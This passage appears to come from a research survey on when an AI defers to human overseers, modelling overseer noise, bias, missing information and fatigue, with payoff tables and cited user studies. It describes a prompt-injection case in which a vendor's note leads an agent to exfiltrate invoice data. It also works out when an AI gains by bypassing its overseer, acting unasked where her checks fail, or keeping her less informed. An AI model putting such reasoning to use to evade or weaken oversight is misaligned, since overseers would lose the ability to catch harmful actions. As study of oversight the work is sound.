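No people took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate, each from its own copy of a shared reward. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the scenarios are designed so that the violation is always avoided if the AI asks and the simulated human oversees. The simulated human never has to judge whether the proposed action is good. Its instructions tell it to oversee when an action is risky, and both players already intervened in about 85% of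 risky states when training began.

This simulated human could hardly tire, either. At each step it receives the task, the current state and short descriptions of the last three states. It has no record of how many questions it answered in earlier tasks, so that number cannot affect its attention.

The convergence theorem doesn't directly explain these results because it concerns players with a separate adjustable probability for each state, which language models don't have. The training method also rewarded each move only for its payoff at that step, while the theorem's players adjust their probabilities to increase the value of the whole run.

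The 99.8% figure is the average of nine runs at 100% and one at 98%, the rate that one miss in fifty risky states would give. If each run was tested on about fifty risky states, a perfect score is weak evidence of perfect attention, because an overseer who misses one in fifty on average would still catch all fifty about 36% of the time.

### One risky state, two equilibria

A single state is enough to show how deference can be stable while safety fails. Take the gridworld's penalties, leave out its small penalty per step, and assume that the proposed action is certainly unsafe and that overseeing always catches it if the AI asks. Both players receive the same payoff:

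| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Ask/oversee and play/trust are both Nash equilibria, because a player who changes alone would lose 49.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Each player gets 49.8 less at play/trust than at ask/oversee, but they would have to change together to leave play/trust.

If the human oversees with probability y, the deference incentive is Δ = 50y − 0.1, which is positive when y is above 0.002, the one-in-500 threshold given earlier. By the same calculation, overseeing is worthwhile for her when the AI asks with probability above 0.002.

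The outcome of learning depends on the players' starting probabilities. If both players adjust their probabilities directly and in equally small steps, they reach ask/oversee when their starting probabilities of asking and overseeing add up to more than 0.004, and play/trust when they add up to less. Players who start by intervening half the time, as in the gridworld, are far above this threshold. An agent that never asks and a human who never oversees start on the wrong side of it and stay at play/trust.

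Random mistakes during learning also tend to favour the safe equilibrium, ask/oversee, in this game. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy independent learners often settle on the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, even when another is better for everyone. In a game with two players and two moves each, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from switching moves alone. Here the products are 49.9 × 49.9 for ask/oversee and 0.1 × 0.1 for play/trust, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one.

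All of this makes deference very robust, but robust deference requires far less attention than safety does:

| Human's attention in risky states | AI's gain from asking (Δ) | Expected violations in 1,000 risky states | Chance of no violation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.8% | 49.8 | 2 | 0.135 |
| 98% | 48.9 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 13.6% | 6.7 | 864 | practically 0 |
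| 0.1% | −0.05 (the AI plays) | 1,000 | 0 |

The last column assumes that her lapses are independent. If they cluster, for example on bad nights, a clean run of 1,000 is more likely, but the expected number of violations is the same. The 13.6% row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. With these penalties, the AI would have a clear reason to ask such an overseer, even though she would let most unsafe actions through.

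The overseer can miss only about one risky state in 100,000 if she is to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a violation. An approximate equilibrium is a poor guide to whether she meets that standard. If the AI always asks, an overseer with 99.8% attention could gain only about 0.1 by never lapsing, so their strategies already form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.1. Missing one in 100,000 corresponds to an ε of about 0.0005, 200 times smaller. The bound on learning time grows as 1/ε², so it becomes 40,000 times larger.

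A decline in the overseer's attention wouldn't show in the AI's behaviour either. If her attention slips from 99.8% to 98%, the expected number of violations rises tenfold, but the AI's gain from asking falls by less than 2%, and it still asks every time.

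## When the overseer makes mistakes

An overseer who makes mistakes can still give an AI good reason to defer. It depends on how she goes wrong. Noise is error that shrinks as the stakes rise, so a noisy overseer often misjudges trivial changes but rarely a disastrous one. Bias pushes her answers in a particular direction and can be as strong for a disaster as for a trifle. Missing information can lead her to approve something harmful even if she reasons flawlessly, because nothing she can see reveals the harm. Any of these could produce the same false approval rate, but they affect the deference incentive differently. (Errors that grow with workload are a separate matter, and come later.)

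### Noise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a noisily rational overseer who approves an action of value U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), an S-shaped function. She approves a worthless action half the time and is almost always right about actions whose value is large compared with β. She is fully rational at β = 0, and her answers approach a coin toss as β grows.

A very similar curve, the probit response Φ(U/β), makes the calculations easier. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The curve describes an overseer who perceives the action's value plus a random error with standard deviation β, and approves if the sum is positive. With β = 1, she misjudges an action worth 0.1 or −0.1 about 46% of the time, an action worth 1 or −1 about 16% of the time, and an action worth 2 or −2 about 2% of the time.

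Suppose the AI's belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for Gaussian variables then splits the value of waiting into two parts. If p is the bell curve's density, then (u − μ)p(u) = −σ²p′(u). Multiplying by π(u) and integrating by parts gives

E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′],

where π′ is the slope of the response function, or how fast her approval probability rises with the action's value.

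The deference incentive Δ subtracts the AI's best alternative from this. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. In both cases, the number that multiplies |μ| is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a correction, and their formula is

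Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction).

The term |μ|Pr(correction) is the AI's expected loss if the overseer's corrections were independent of the action's value. The AI's best guess is worth |μ| more than the opposite choice, so each such correction would lose |μ| on average.

The AI gains σ²E[π′] because her corrections are not random. This term equals the covariance between her approvals and the action's value, which is what made a rational overseer useful in the coding example. It is large when the AI has much to learn (σ is large) and her answers respond sharply to value in the range the AI thinks likely (E[π′] is large). For a rational overseer, all of π's slope is at zero, where her answer jumps from no to yes, so E[π′] is the density of the AI's belief at zero.

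With the probit response, both terms have a closed form. Write s = √(σ² + β²) and φ for the standard bell curve's density. Then

Δ = (σ²/s)φ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

For an action that the AI expects to be worth 1:

| AI's uncertainty σ | Overseer's noise β | Gain from informative answers | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | +0.083 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |
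| 2 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.327 | +0.32 |

With σ = 1, the incentive disappears when β reaches about 0.88. This overseer still judges an action worth 1 or −1 correctly about 87% of the time, so an overseer doesn't have to be very bad to lose the AI's deference. Most of the fall in Δ between the first two rows comes from the second term. Noise makes her answers slightly less informative, but mainly it makes her overrule the AI more often.

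The last row shows that the AI's uncertainty can make up for the overseer's noise. When σ doubles, she overrules the AI even more often, but the AI has much more to learn from her, so it goes back to deferring. If μ = 0, the AI has no best guess for her to override, so deferring is best however noisy she is, unless her answers are completely random. The toddler in the self-driving car is the opposite case, because the car is nearly sure what to do and the toddler's choice is nearly random.

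The overseer can prevent harm even when Δ is negative. In the second row, if the AI's belief is accurate, about 16 of every 100 proposals are harmful. The overseer would stop about 11 of those, along with about 13 good ones. The AI bypasses her because the good actions she would stop are worth slightly more (0.02 per proposal) than the harm she would prevent. Someone who cared more about avoiding harm than about losing benefits would want the AI to ask her.

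A designer could get this result by making the AI believe that σ is 2 when it is 1. The AI would then defer, losing an average of 0.02 per proposal, and the number of harmful actions that run would fall from 16 to 5 in every 100. In this example the reduction in harm is worth the loss, but the trade-off is worse for an AI with many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduces such an AI's usefulness more steeply.

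### Other models of an overseer who errs

The formula above holds for any smooth response function, but only if the AI's belief is Gaussian. Wängberg and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They define a human as p-rational if she picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. In their analysis, they replace her with a rational player who has her true payoffs with probability p and the exact opposite payoffs otherwise.

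This splits the game into four cases, depending on whether the action is good or harmful and whether the human's payoffs are true or reversed. The human and the robot want the same thing if her payoffs are true, but whatever one gains the other loses if they are reversed. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, so it averages over them. It should bypass her if the good actions she would wrongly stop are worth more, on average, than the harm she would rightly stop. A sign error in the paper's printed corollary obscures this condition, but it follows from the proof of the main theorem. In the coding example, with free feedback, the condition is 8(1 − g) > 6(1 − b).

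*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* includes the objection that it is counterintuitive to model a fallible human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. The objection matters little when she has only two replies, because if she doesn't choose the better one, she chooses the worse one, whatever the reason. It would matter with three or more replies, because she could make a mistake without choosing the worst. Wängberg and colleagues also do not say where the robot gets its estimates of her error rates, and their game lasts one round.

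The signalling-game paper models a robot that has to learn the human's preferences. In its running example, the robot proposes a new risotto recipe to replace the best one the human knows. She first compares pairs of recipes, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she would like any recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. It then imposes the new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets her decide. Random errors affect her valuations both when she compares recipes and when she makes the final decision.

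The human's noise makes her final decision less reliable, which weakens the robot's incentive to defer. But noisy comparisons also tend to leave the robot less sure of her preferences, which strengthens that incentive. The paper proves that if the human is noisy, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then not always. Whether an uncertain robot defers depends on a comparison like the one in the table.

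The paper also considers an overseer whose choices involve no randomness. She can't tell apart two options whose values differ by less than some threshold, and she always chooses correctly when the difference is larger. If the robot is certain of her preferences, asking her makes the outcome worse only when the options are too close for her to tell apart. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should ask depends on how it values the reply "I can't choose". A cautious robot assumes the worst possible value for that reply and asks less often than one that assumes the best. The paper leaves repeated play and the effect of the robot's starting beliefs to future work.

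### Bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and judging it independently. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that trust, workload and the system's reliability all affect how much people rely on it, and that reliable automation can make people monitor it less. An AI that is usually right can therefore make its overseers more likely to miss its rare failures.

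A simple model of automation bias assumes that the overseer approves without checking with probability a and is otherwise rational. If the AI already favours acting, its incentive to defer, Δ, is 1 − a times what it would be with a rational overseer. With μ = σ = 1 and a = 0.5, Δ falls from 0.083 to 0.042. The AI still asks, because the overseer's refusals are always right, but half of all harmful actions go ahead, regardless of how harmful they are. If the AI instead expects the action to be harmful, with μ = −1, it does better to drop the action than to ask once a is above about 8%, because she might approve it without checking.

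Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first value or option they see. Suppose the AI tells the overseer that it estimates its action is worth 1, and the overseer, who would otherwise judge perfectly, averages that estimate with her own. She then approves every action worth more than −1. With μ = σ = 1, she lets through about 86% of harmful actions, and Δ falls from 0.083 to 0.031. She still never stops a good action, so the AI gains by asking her as long as the penalty for a question is below 0.031.

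In these examples, bias weakens the AI's reason to ask but leaves her more likely to approve good actions than harmful ones. A bias towards polished proposals can reverse this. Suppose she approves 90% of fluent, well-presented proposals and 40% of clumsy ones, whatever they do. If 80% of harmful proposals are fluent but only 30% of good ones are, perhaps because an attacker wrote the harmful ones or because training on human approval favoured them, her approval rates are

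b = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

g = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

With the payoffs of the coding example, and if asking carries no penalty, asking the overseer is worth 8 × 0.55 − 6 × 0.80 = −0.4. Acting alone is worth 2 and doing nothing is worth 0, so asking is the worst of the three options. She doesn't want harm. Her approvals correlate with it only because she prefers fluency, perhaps without knowing it, and fluency correlates with harm.

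In the Gaussian formula, E[π′] is negative in this case. The term that normally favors deference becomes negative, and the other term is never positive, so Δ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore list a non-negative E[π′] as a necessary condition for deferring.

Making the AI more uncertain can make up for noise in the overseer's answers, but it does not help if her answers favour worse actions over better ones across the whole range of values, because a larger σ² then multiplies a negative number. It could help if polish misleads her only about moderate harms and she still recognises a catastrophe, because a more uncertain AI would give more weight to extreme outcomes, where her answers are good.

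### Missing information

An overseer without noise or bias can still be wrong about an action if the AI knows something she doesn't. Garber and colleagues study this in their partially observable off-switch game, in which each player sees only part of the situation. Both players want the same outcome, the human is perfectly rational, and asking her doesn't lower their payoff.

In the file-deletion example from earlier, the user knows only her system's version and the AI knows only the code's. The payoffs for running the code are:

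| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the pair's average payoff is at most 1 when the AI always asks, but 7/4 when it asks only about new code. Here the AI doesn't ask about old code, even though the human is perfectly rational, because she would refuse it on the old system, where it works.

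If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve exactly the two cases that work, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal way to play in which it always defers. Less reassuringly, they also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal way to play in which it never defers, even if neither of them knows the full situation.

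It would be natural to expect that giving the human more information always makes the AI defer more, but Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In a variant of the example, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by asking every time. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average of 1. If she can see the full number, the AI does best by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. She then approves type B on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 4/3.

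The gain comes with more harm. No harmful code ran when she saw only one digit, but now that she sees the full number, type A code runs on version 1.1 in one case out of six, with a payoff of −2. The pair accepts this because it also earns +3 from running type B code on that version, which it could not safely do before.

Better communication can backfire in the same way if it is incomplete. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one extra message makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring. Allowing more communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, even when it reduces deference.

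Garber and colleagues also study a human who infers nothing from being asked by the AI, which they consider closer to how people act when they can't coordinate beforehand. The AI still sometimes defers less when she knows more. With such a human, extra information can even lower the pair's payoff, so the AI could gain by keeping her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an AI may act against a human's real preferences even if it bypasses her only when this raises the payoff they share, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

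### What reviewers miss when they lack information

Evidence suggests that people who approve AI actions often lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems between AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, approval prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

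*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much this matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

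The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The final column below applies the measured rates to the coding example, where each question carries a penalty of 1.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Δ in the coding example |
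|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | +1.0 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | +1.6 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | +2.1 |
| The same facts, linked to the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | +2.4 |

Better information substantially reduced false approvals, although reviewers took longer and refused a few more harmless requests. It is less certain that organising the facts helps more than just providing them. After statistical adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

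Even when reviewers had all the facts, they approved between a quarter and a third of harmful requests. Some of these requests contained a visible violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Hossain and colleagues report that reviewers approved 10 of 40 such requests with the full log and 7 of 40 with the linked version. Missing information therefore explains only part of the false approval rate on the simplest screen. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a much higher share than most reviewers would see at work, and this may have made the volunteers more suspicious than usual.

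### What reviewers miss when the evidence is available

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action individually let through about 40% of the overreaching ones.

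Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They let through about 20 percentage points more overreach than the first group, even though they saw fewer prompts. Mostly they had chosen "ask" and then said yes. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user can welcome an action that she didn't request.

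The study by Dissanayake and colleagues has a clearer standard of error, because the code either met the requirements or didn't. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that obviously failed the automatic checks in two, and faulty code that passed them in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

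Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 (about 61%) of the 71 tasks that had a silent fault and a usable result. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault, so an AI would learn little from an overseer's confidence about whether to trust her approval.

Noise alone can't explain an error rate this high. A noisily rational overseer approves any given harmful action less than half the time, since both the logistic and probit curves are below one half when U is negative. A rate above one half means something is biasing her towards approval. In this experiment, it could be the passing checks, the agent's polished output or the effort of looking further. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to Anthropic's testers, who approved a plainly dangerous command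 about 86% of the time.

Most participants who missed a fault had made some effort to check. They did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the effort often failed at a later step:

- In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5 tasks they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one.
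- In 5 tasks they produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it.
- In 4 tasks they recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it.

In one task, for example, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The stakes may also have affected the results. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a high-stakes task more. A noisily rational overseer should check more when the stakes are higher, but this protects her only if she can tell that they are high, and a silent fault can hide both the error and the stakes.

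Error rates varied widely between people and between tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed the fault 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. If an overseer in the coding example had those catch rates and approved all good proposals, the agent would gain 3.5 by asking her about proposals like the easiest task and lose about 0.5 by asking about proposals like the hardest. It would therefore act without asking on the kind of proposal whose faults she usually misses.

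## When asking wears the overseer out

If answering questions tires the overseer, her error rate depends on how often the AI asks. Each escalation (sending a proposed action to a human for a decision) adds to her workload, which makes her less reliable and so reduces the value of all the other questions she has to answer.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose the coding agent's overseer makes no mistakes when fresh. She always approves good proposals (g = 1), but her false approval rate b equals q, the share of proposals that the agent sends her. If she sees half of the proposals, she approves half of the harmful ones among them, and if she sees all of them, she approves everything. The agent can't tell good proposals from harmful ones, so it picks which ones to send at random.

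A proposal that the agent handles alone is worth 2, and one that it sends to her is worth 7 − 6q. The average value per proposal is

(1 − q) × 2 + q × (7 − 6q) = 2 + 5q − 6q².

| Share escalated (q) | Δ for one more request | Average value | Harmful actions run per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 2 | 20 |
| 5/12 | +2.5 | 3.04 | 15.1 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 2 | 17.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 20 |

A designer who tests the overseer while she is fresh will measure b = 0. If the designer treats that rate as fixed, the best policy in the model is to ask every time, with a predicted average value of 7. The actual average is 1, which is worse than having no overseer, and just as many harmful actions run as without one.

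An agent that keeps track of b but takes it as given does slightly better. Its deference incentive is Δ = 5 − 6q, so it asks more often while q is below 5/6 and less often while q is above it. At q = 5/6, asking and acting alone are both worth 2. The overseer still prevents almost three harmful actions per 100 proposals, but the interruptions cancel out the benefit. This outcome is stable because if she comes back rested from a holiday, asking becomes more valuable and the agent asks more until she is as tired as before. An observer would see the AI reliably refer five out of six actions to a human, although on average this adds nothing.

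The best share is lower because each extra request tires her and makes her answers to the others worse. The request itself gains 5 − 6q, but her extra tiredness lowers the value of the other requests by 6q in total. The gain and loss are equal at q = 5/12, where the average value is about 3.04. Each request is still worth 2.5 more than acting alone there, but asking more often would lower the total.

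Drivers on a busy road have the same problem, since each of them considers their own delay but not the delay they cause to others. A toll can fix it. Similarly, if the designer raises the agent's penalty per request from 1 to 3.5, an agent that takes b as given settles at 5/12. But the designer has to know the fatigue curve to set the right penalty.

Mild fatigue doesn't change the policy. If b = kq, the best share is 5/(12k), so asking every time is still best if k is at most 5/12, meaning that reviewing everything raises her false approval rate to no more than about 42%. The average value would also rise a lot, to 6.6, if the agent could identify the harmful proposals and sent her only those, which would make q 0.2.

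### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Turan simulates a guard that tries to make this kind of selection. It gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability at the ℓ-th review is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is her capacity. With C = 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. She then loses two percentage points of reliability with each review until the 65th, and from there on she catches only one dangerous action in five.

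Turan chose difficult actions, 83 of which need approval or should never run. The guard sorts them poorly, and it can avoid missing any dangerous action only by escalating practically all the safe ones too. Since a miss carries a much larger penalty than a false alarm, the best policy with a tireless reviewer is to escalate almost everything. With a reviewer who tires, it is safer to escalate less:

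| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that run at that rate | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak below full escalation is a modelling result, as Turan says, because the fatigue curve is assumed. It also depends on the guard's scores. Under this curve, escalating one more dangerous action always raises the expected number caught by at least 0.2, even if it pushes other reviews further back in the queue. Escalation lowers the number caught only when safe actions use up the reviewer's attention while she is fresh. If the guard's scores were random, escalating everything would be best, because even an exhausted reviewer catches some dangerous actions.

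This is also why the safest rate is so high. Escalating 64% of the actions means 80 reviews, eight times the smallest capacity. But in the b = q example, extra requests make every answer worse, and an overseer who reviews every action catches nothing. Both curves fall with workload, but they imply different policies for an agent that can't sort its proposals.

### A reviewer who warms up first

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON, a method from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns whether to give each case to an AI or to a human expert. Most such methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead let it depend on n, the number of cases the expert has handled in the session:

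- Up to the peak at n_peak, accuracy is w_start + (w_peak − w_start)(n/n_peak)².
- After that, it is w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))), an S-shaped fall towards w_base. The number k sets how steep the fall is, and n_mid marks its midpoint.

In one example setting with a session of 200 cases, the overseer's accuracy rises from 90% to almost 100% over the first 10 cases, then falls to 85% by the 75th and about 70% by the 120th. Questions improve the overseer's later answers during the warm-up but worsen them once fatigue sets in, so an AI that considers only the present question asks too little at first and too much later.

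FALCON includes the human's workload in the state, as a count that goes up by one when the human takes a case and stays the same when the AI does. The system therefore learns a policy for the whole session that aims to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the human's share of cases within a set limit. Including the count makes the human stationary again, just as including the hour did for the night-shift reviewer.

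The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images, including colon tissue slides and photographs of everyday objects, with simulated experts. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between AI and human. On CIFAR-100, the photographs of objects, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best of four earlier methods scored 71.0. On the other three sets its lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. In a further test on CIFAR-100, they trained each method on the same kind of fatigue that it later faced:

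| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best earlier method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

Modelling fatigue matters little if the expert hardly tires. FALCON also performed best when the researchers used a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the expert's answers were still simulated, and the simulation assumed that every case was equally tiring and that the expert recovered only between sessions.

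Recovery could change the best policy considerably. Suppose only yesterday's workload affects the coding agent's overseer, so that b equals yesterday's q. The agent could then alternate between sending her every proposal one day and none the next. This would give an average value of 4.5, compared with 3.04 for sending 5/12 of proposals every day.

FALCON's simulated errors also differ from the ones that matter most in oversight. Its tired expert picks a wrong label at random, whereas a tired reviewer of an AI's actions may approve more of them. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate, so a curve of overall accuracy would barely show the problem.

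### How people's attention declines

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace more than 75 years of research on tiring observers to Norman Mackworth. He found in 1948 that people watching or listening for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it happens in the first 15.

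Observers might detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from noise, or because they want stronger evidence before they report one. These two changes affect an oversight game differently. Suppose the coding agent's overseer forms a noisy impression of how dangerous each proposal is, and this impression averages two standard deviations higher for harmful proposals than for good ones. She refuses a proposal if the impression is above some threshold.

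| Overseer | g | b | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.84 | 0.16 | +2.8 |
| Needs a stronger impression before refusing | 0.98 | 0.50 | +1.8 |
| Half as good at telling harmful from good | 0.69 | 0.31 | +0.7 |

The overseer who has become reluctant to refuse lets through more harm than the one who has lost sensitivity, but the agent gains more by asking the reluctant overseer because she rarely blocks good work. So we can infer little about how much harm an overseer is missing from the fact that the agent is still willing to ask.

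Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about which change is responsible. Klein and Feltmate describe a meta-analysis of 42 studies that found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 on a standardised scale, usually considered a medium to large effect. Earlier reviews had mostly found a higher threshold for reporting. More recent critics suggest that observers may stop looking for a while, like an overseer who sometimes approves without checking.

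It is also unclear how much of the decline an AI's requests would cause. In the meta-analysis, sensitivity fell more when events were more frequent in two of four types of task, and slightly less in the other two. The loop exists only if the requests, and not just time on duty, tire the overseer.

### Alerts that doctors ignore

Evidence from ordinary work comes from medical records software, which shows clinicians drug warnings and reminders about recommended care that they can accept or override. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 330,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years.

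Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. But acceptance was not associated with the number of patients or visits. The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline in acceptance as clinicians got used to them.

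These results support the idea that people answer less well when they get more requests, but not that the decline depends only on total workload. They fit better with clinicians learning that many alerts aren't worth reading. In that case, removing the useless alerts would help more than rest, and a model of the reviewer would need to track what she has been asked as well as how often.

If each additional reminder caused the 30% drop in acceptance, however many were already shown, the number of reminders accepted per visit would be proportional to m × 0.7^m, where m is the number shown. This is highest at about 2.8 reminders, just below the median of 3.2 that these clinicians received. But the study compared clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders experimentally, so clinicians with more complicated patients may have had both more reminders and better reasons to override them.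 The researchers also didn't check which overrides were mistakes.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. In the coding example, where 20% of proposals are harmful and the overseer approves every good one, a 97% approval rate would mean that the overseer also approves 85% of the harmful ones (b = 0.85). But the approval rate alone can't show that users are tired, because if only 1% of prompts are harmful, a perfectly attentive user could approve 99% of them all.

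Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because every approval of a planted command was a mistake. The testers' catch rate fell over a session, which is consistent with the loop. But they missed about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue can explain at most the later 12-point drop. Turan's model assumes that the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable, and a model with that assumption would wrongly attribute these testers' early misses to fatigue.

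Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and the plans they reject aren't necessarily dangerous.

Frequent permission prompts can lead users to stop overseeing the agent. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Fatigue models usually assume instead that the human keeps answering, but less well.

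Approvals from a tired overseer can also mislead an AI that learns from them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. They also warn of a slower loss of skill, which rest would not restore.

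### Many agents and few reviewers

An overseer who never tires can still have too little time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four agent sessions in parallel, with an automated check instead of approval prompts. If four sessions each asked for one approval a minute, the engineer would have 15 seconds for each request and no time for anything else. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 39 seconds with a full log and 16 seconds with the barest approval screen, where they approved 55% of harmful requests. A company with 100 agents, each asking once a minute, would receive 6,000 requests an hour. If each review took 39 seconds, the company would need 65 people reviewing without a pause.

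Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model the delay from queueing cases for human review. Cases arrive at random, and a controller either lets an algorithm decide each one or adds it to a queue for a fixed team of experts. Most earlier work assigns a constant cost to each human review. In their model, each case added to the queue also delays the cases behind it, and they call the expected loss from adding one more case the "shadow price" of capacity. The controller should escalate a case only if the expected loss from letting the algorithm decide exceeds the review cost plus this shadow price.

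They prove that the risk threshold for escalation should rise as the queue grows and fall when the algorithm becomes less reliable. But the algorithm's failures also increase the demand for reviews. If arrivals and unreliability are too high in combination, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. In this model, a backlog makes the experts slower to respond but no less accurate. A real team might keep up by skimming, which would shorten the queue but raise b.

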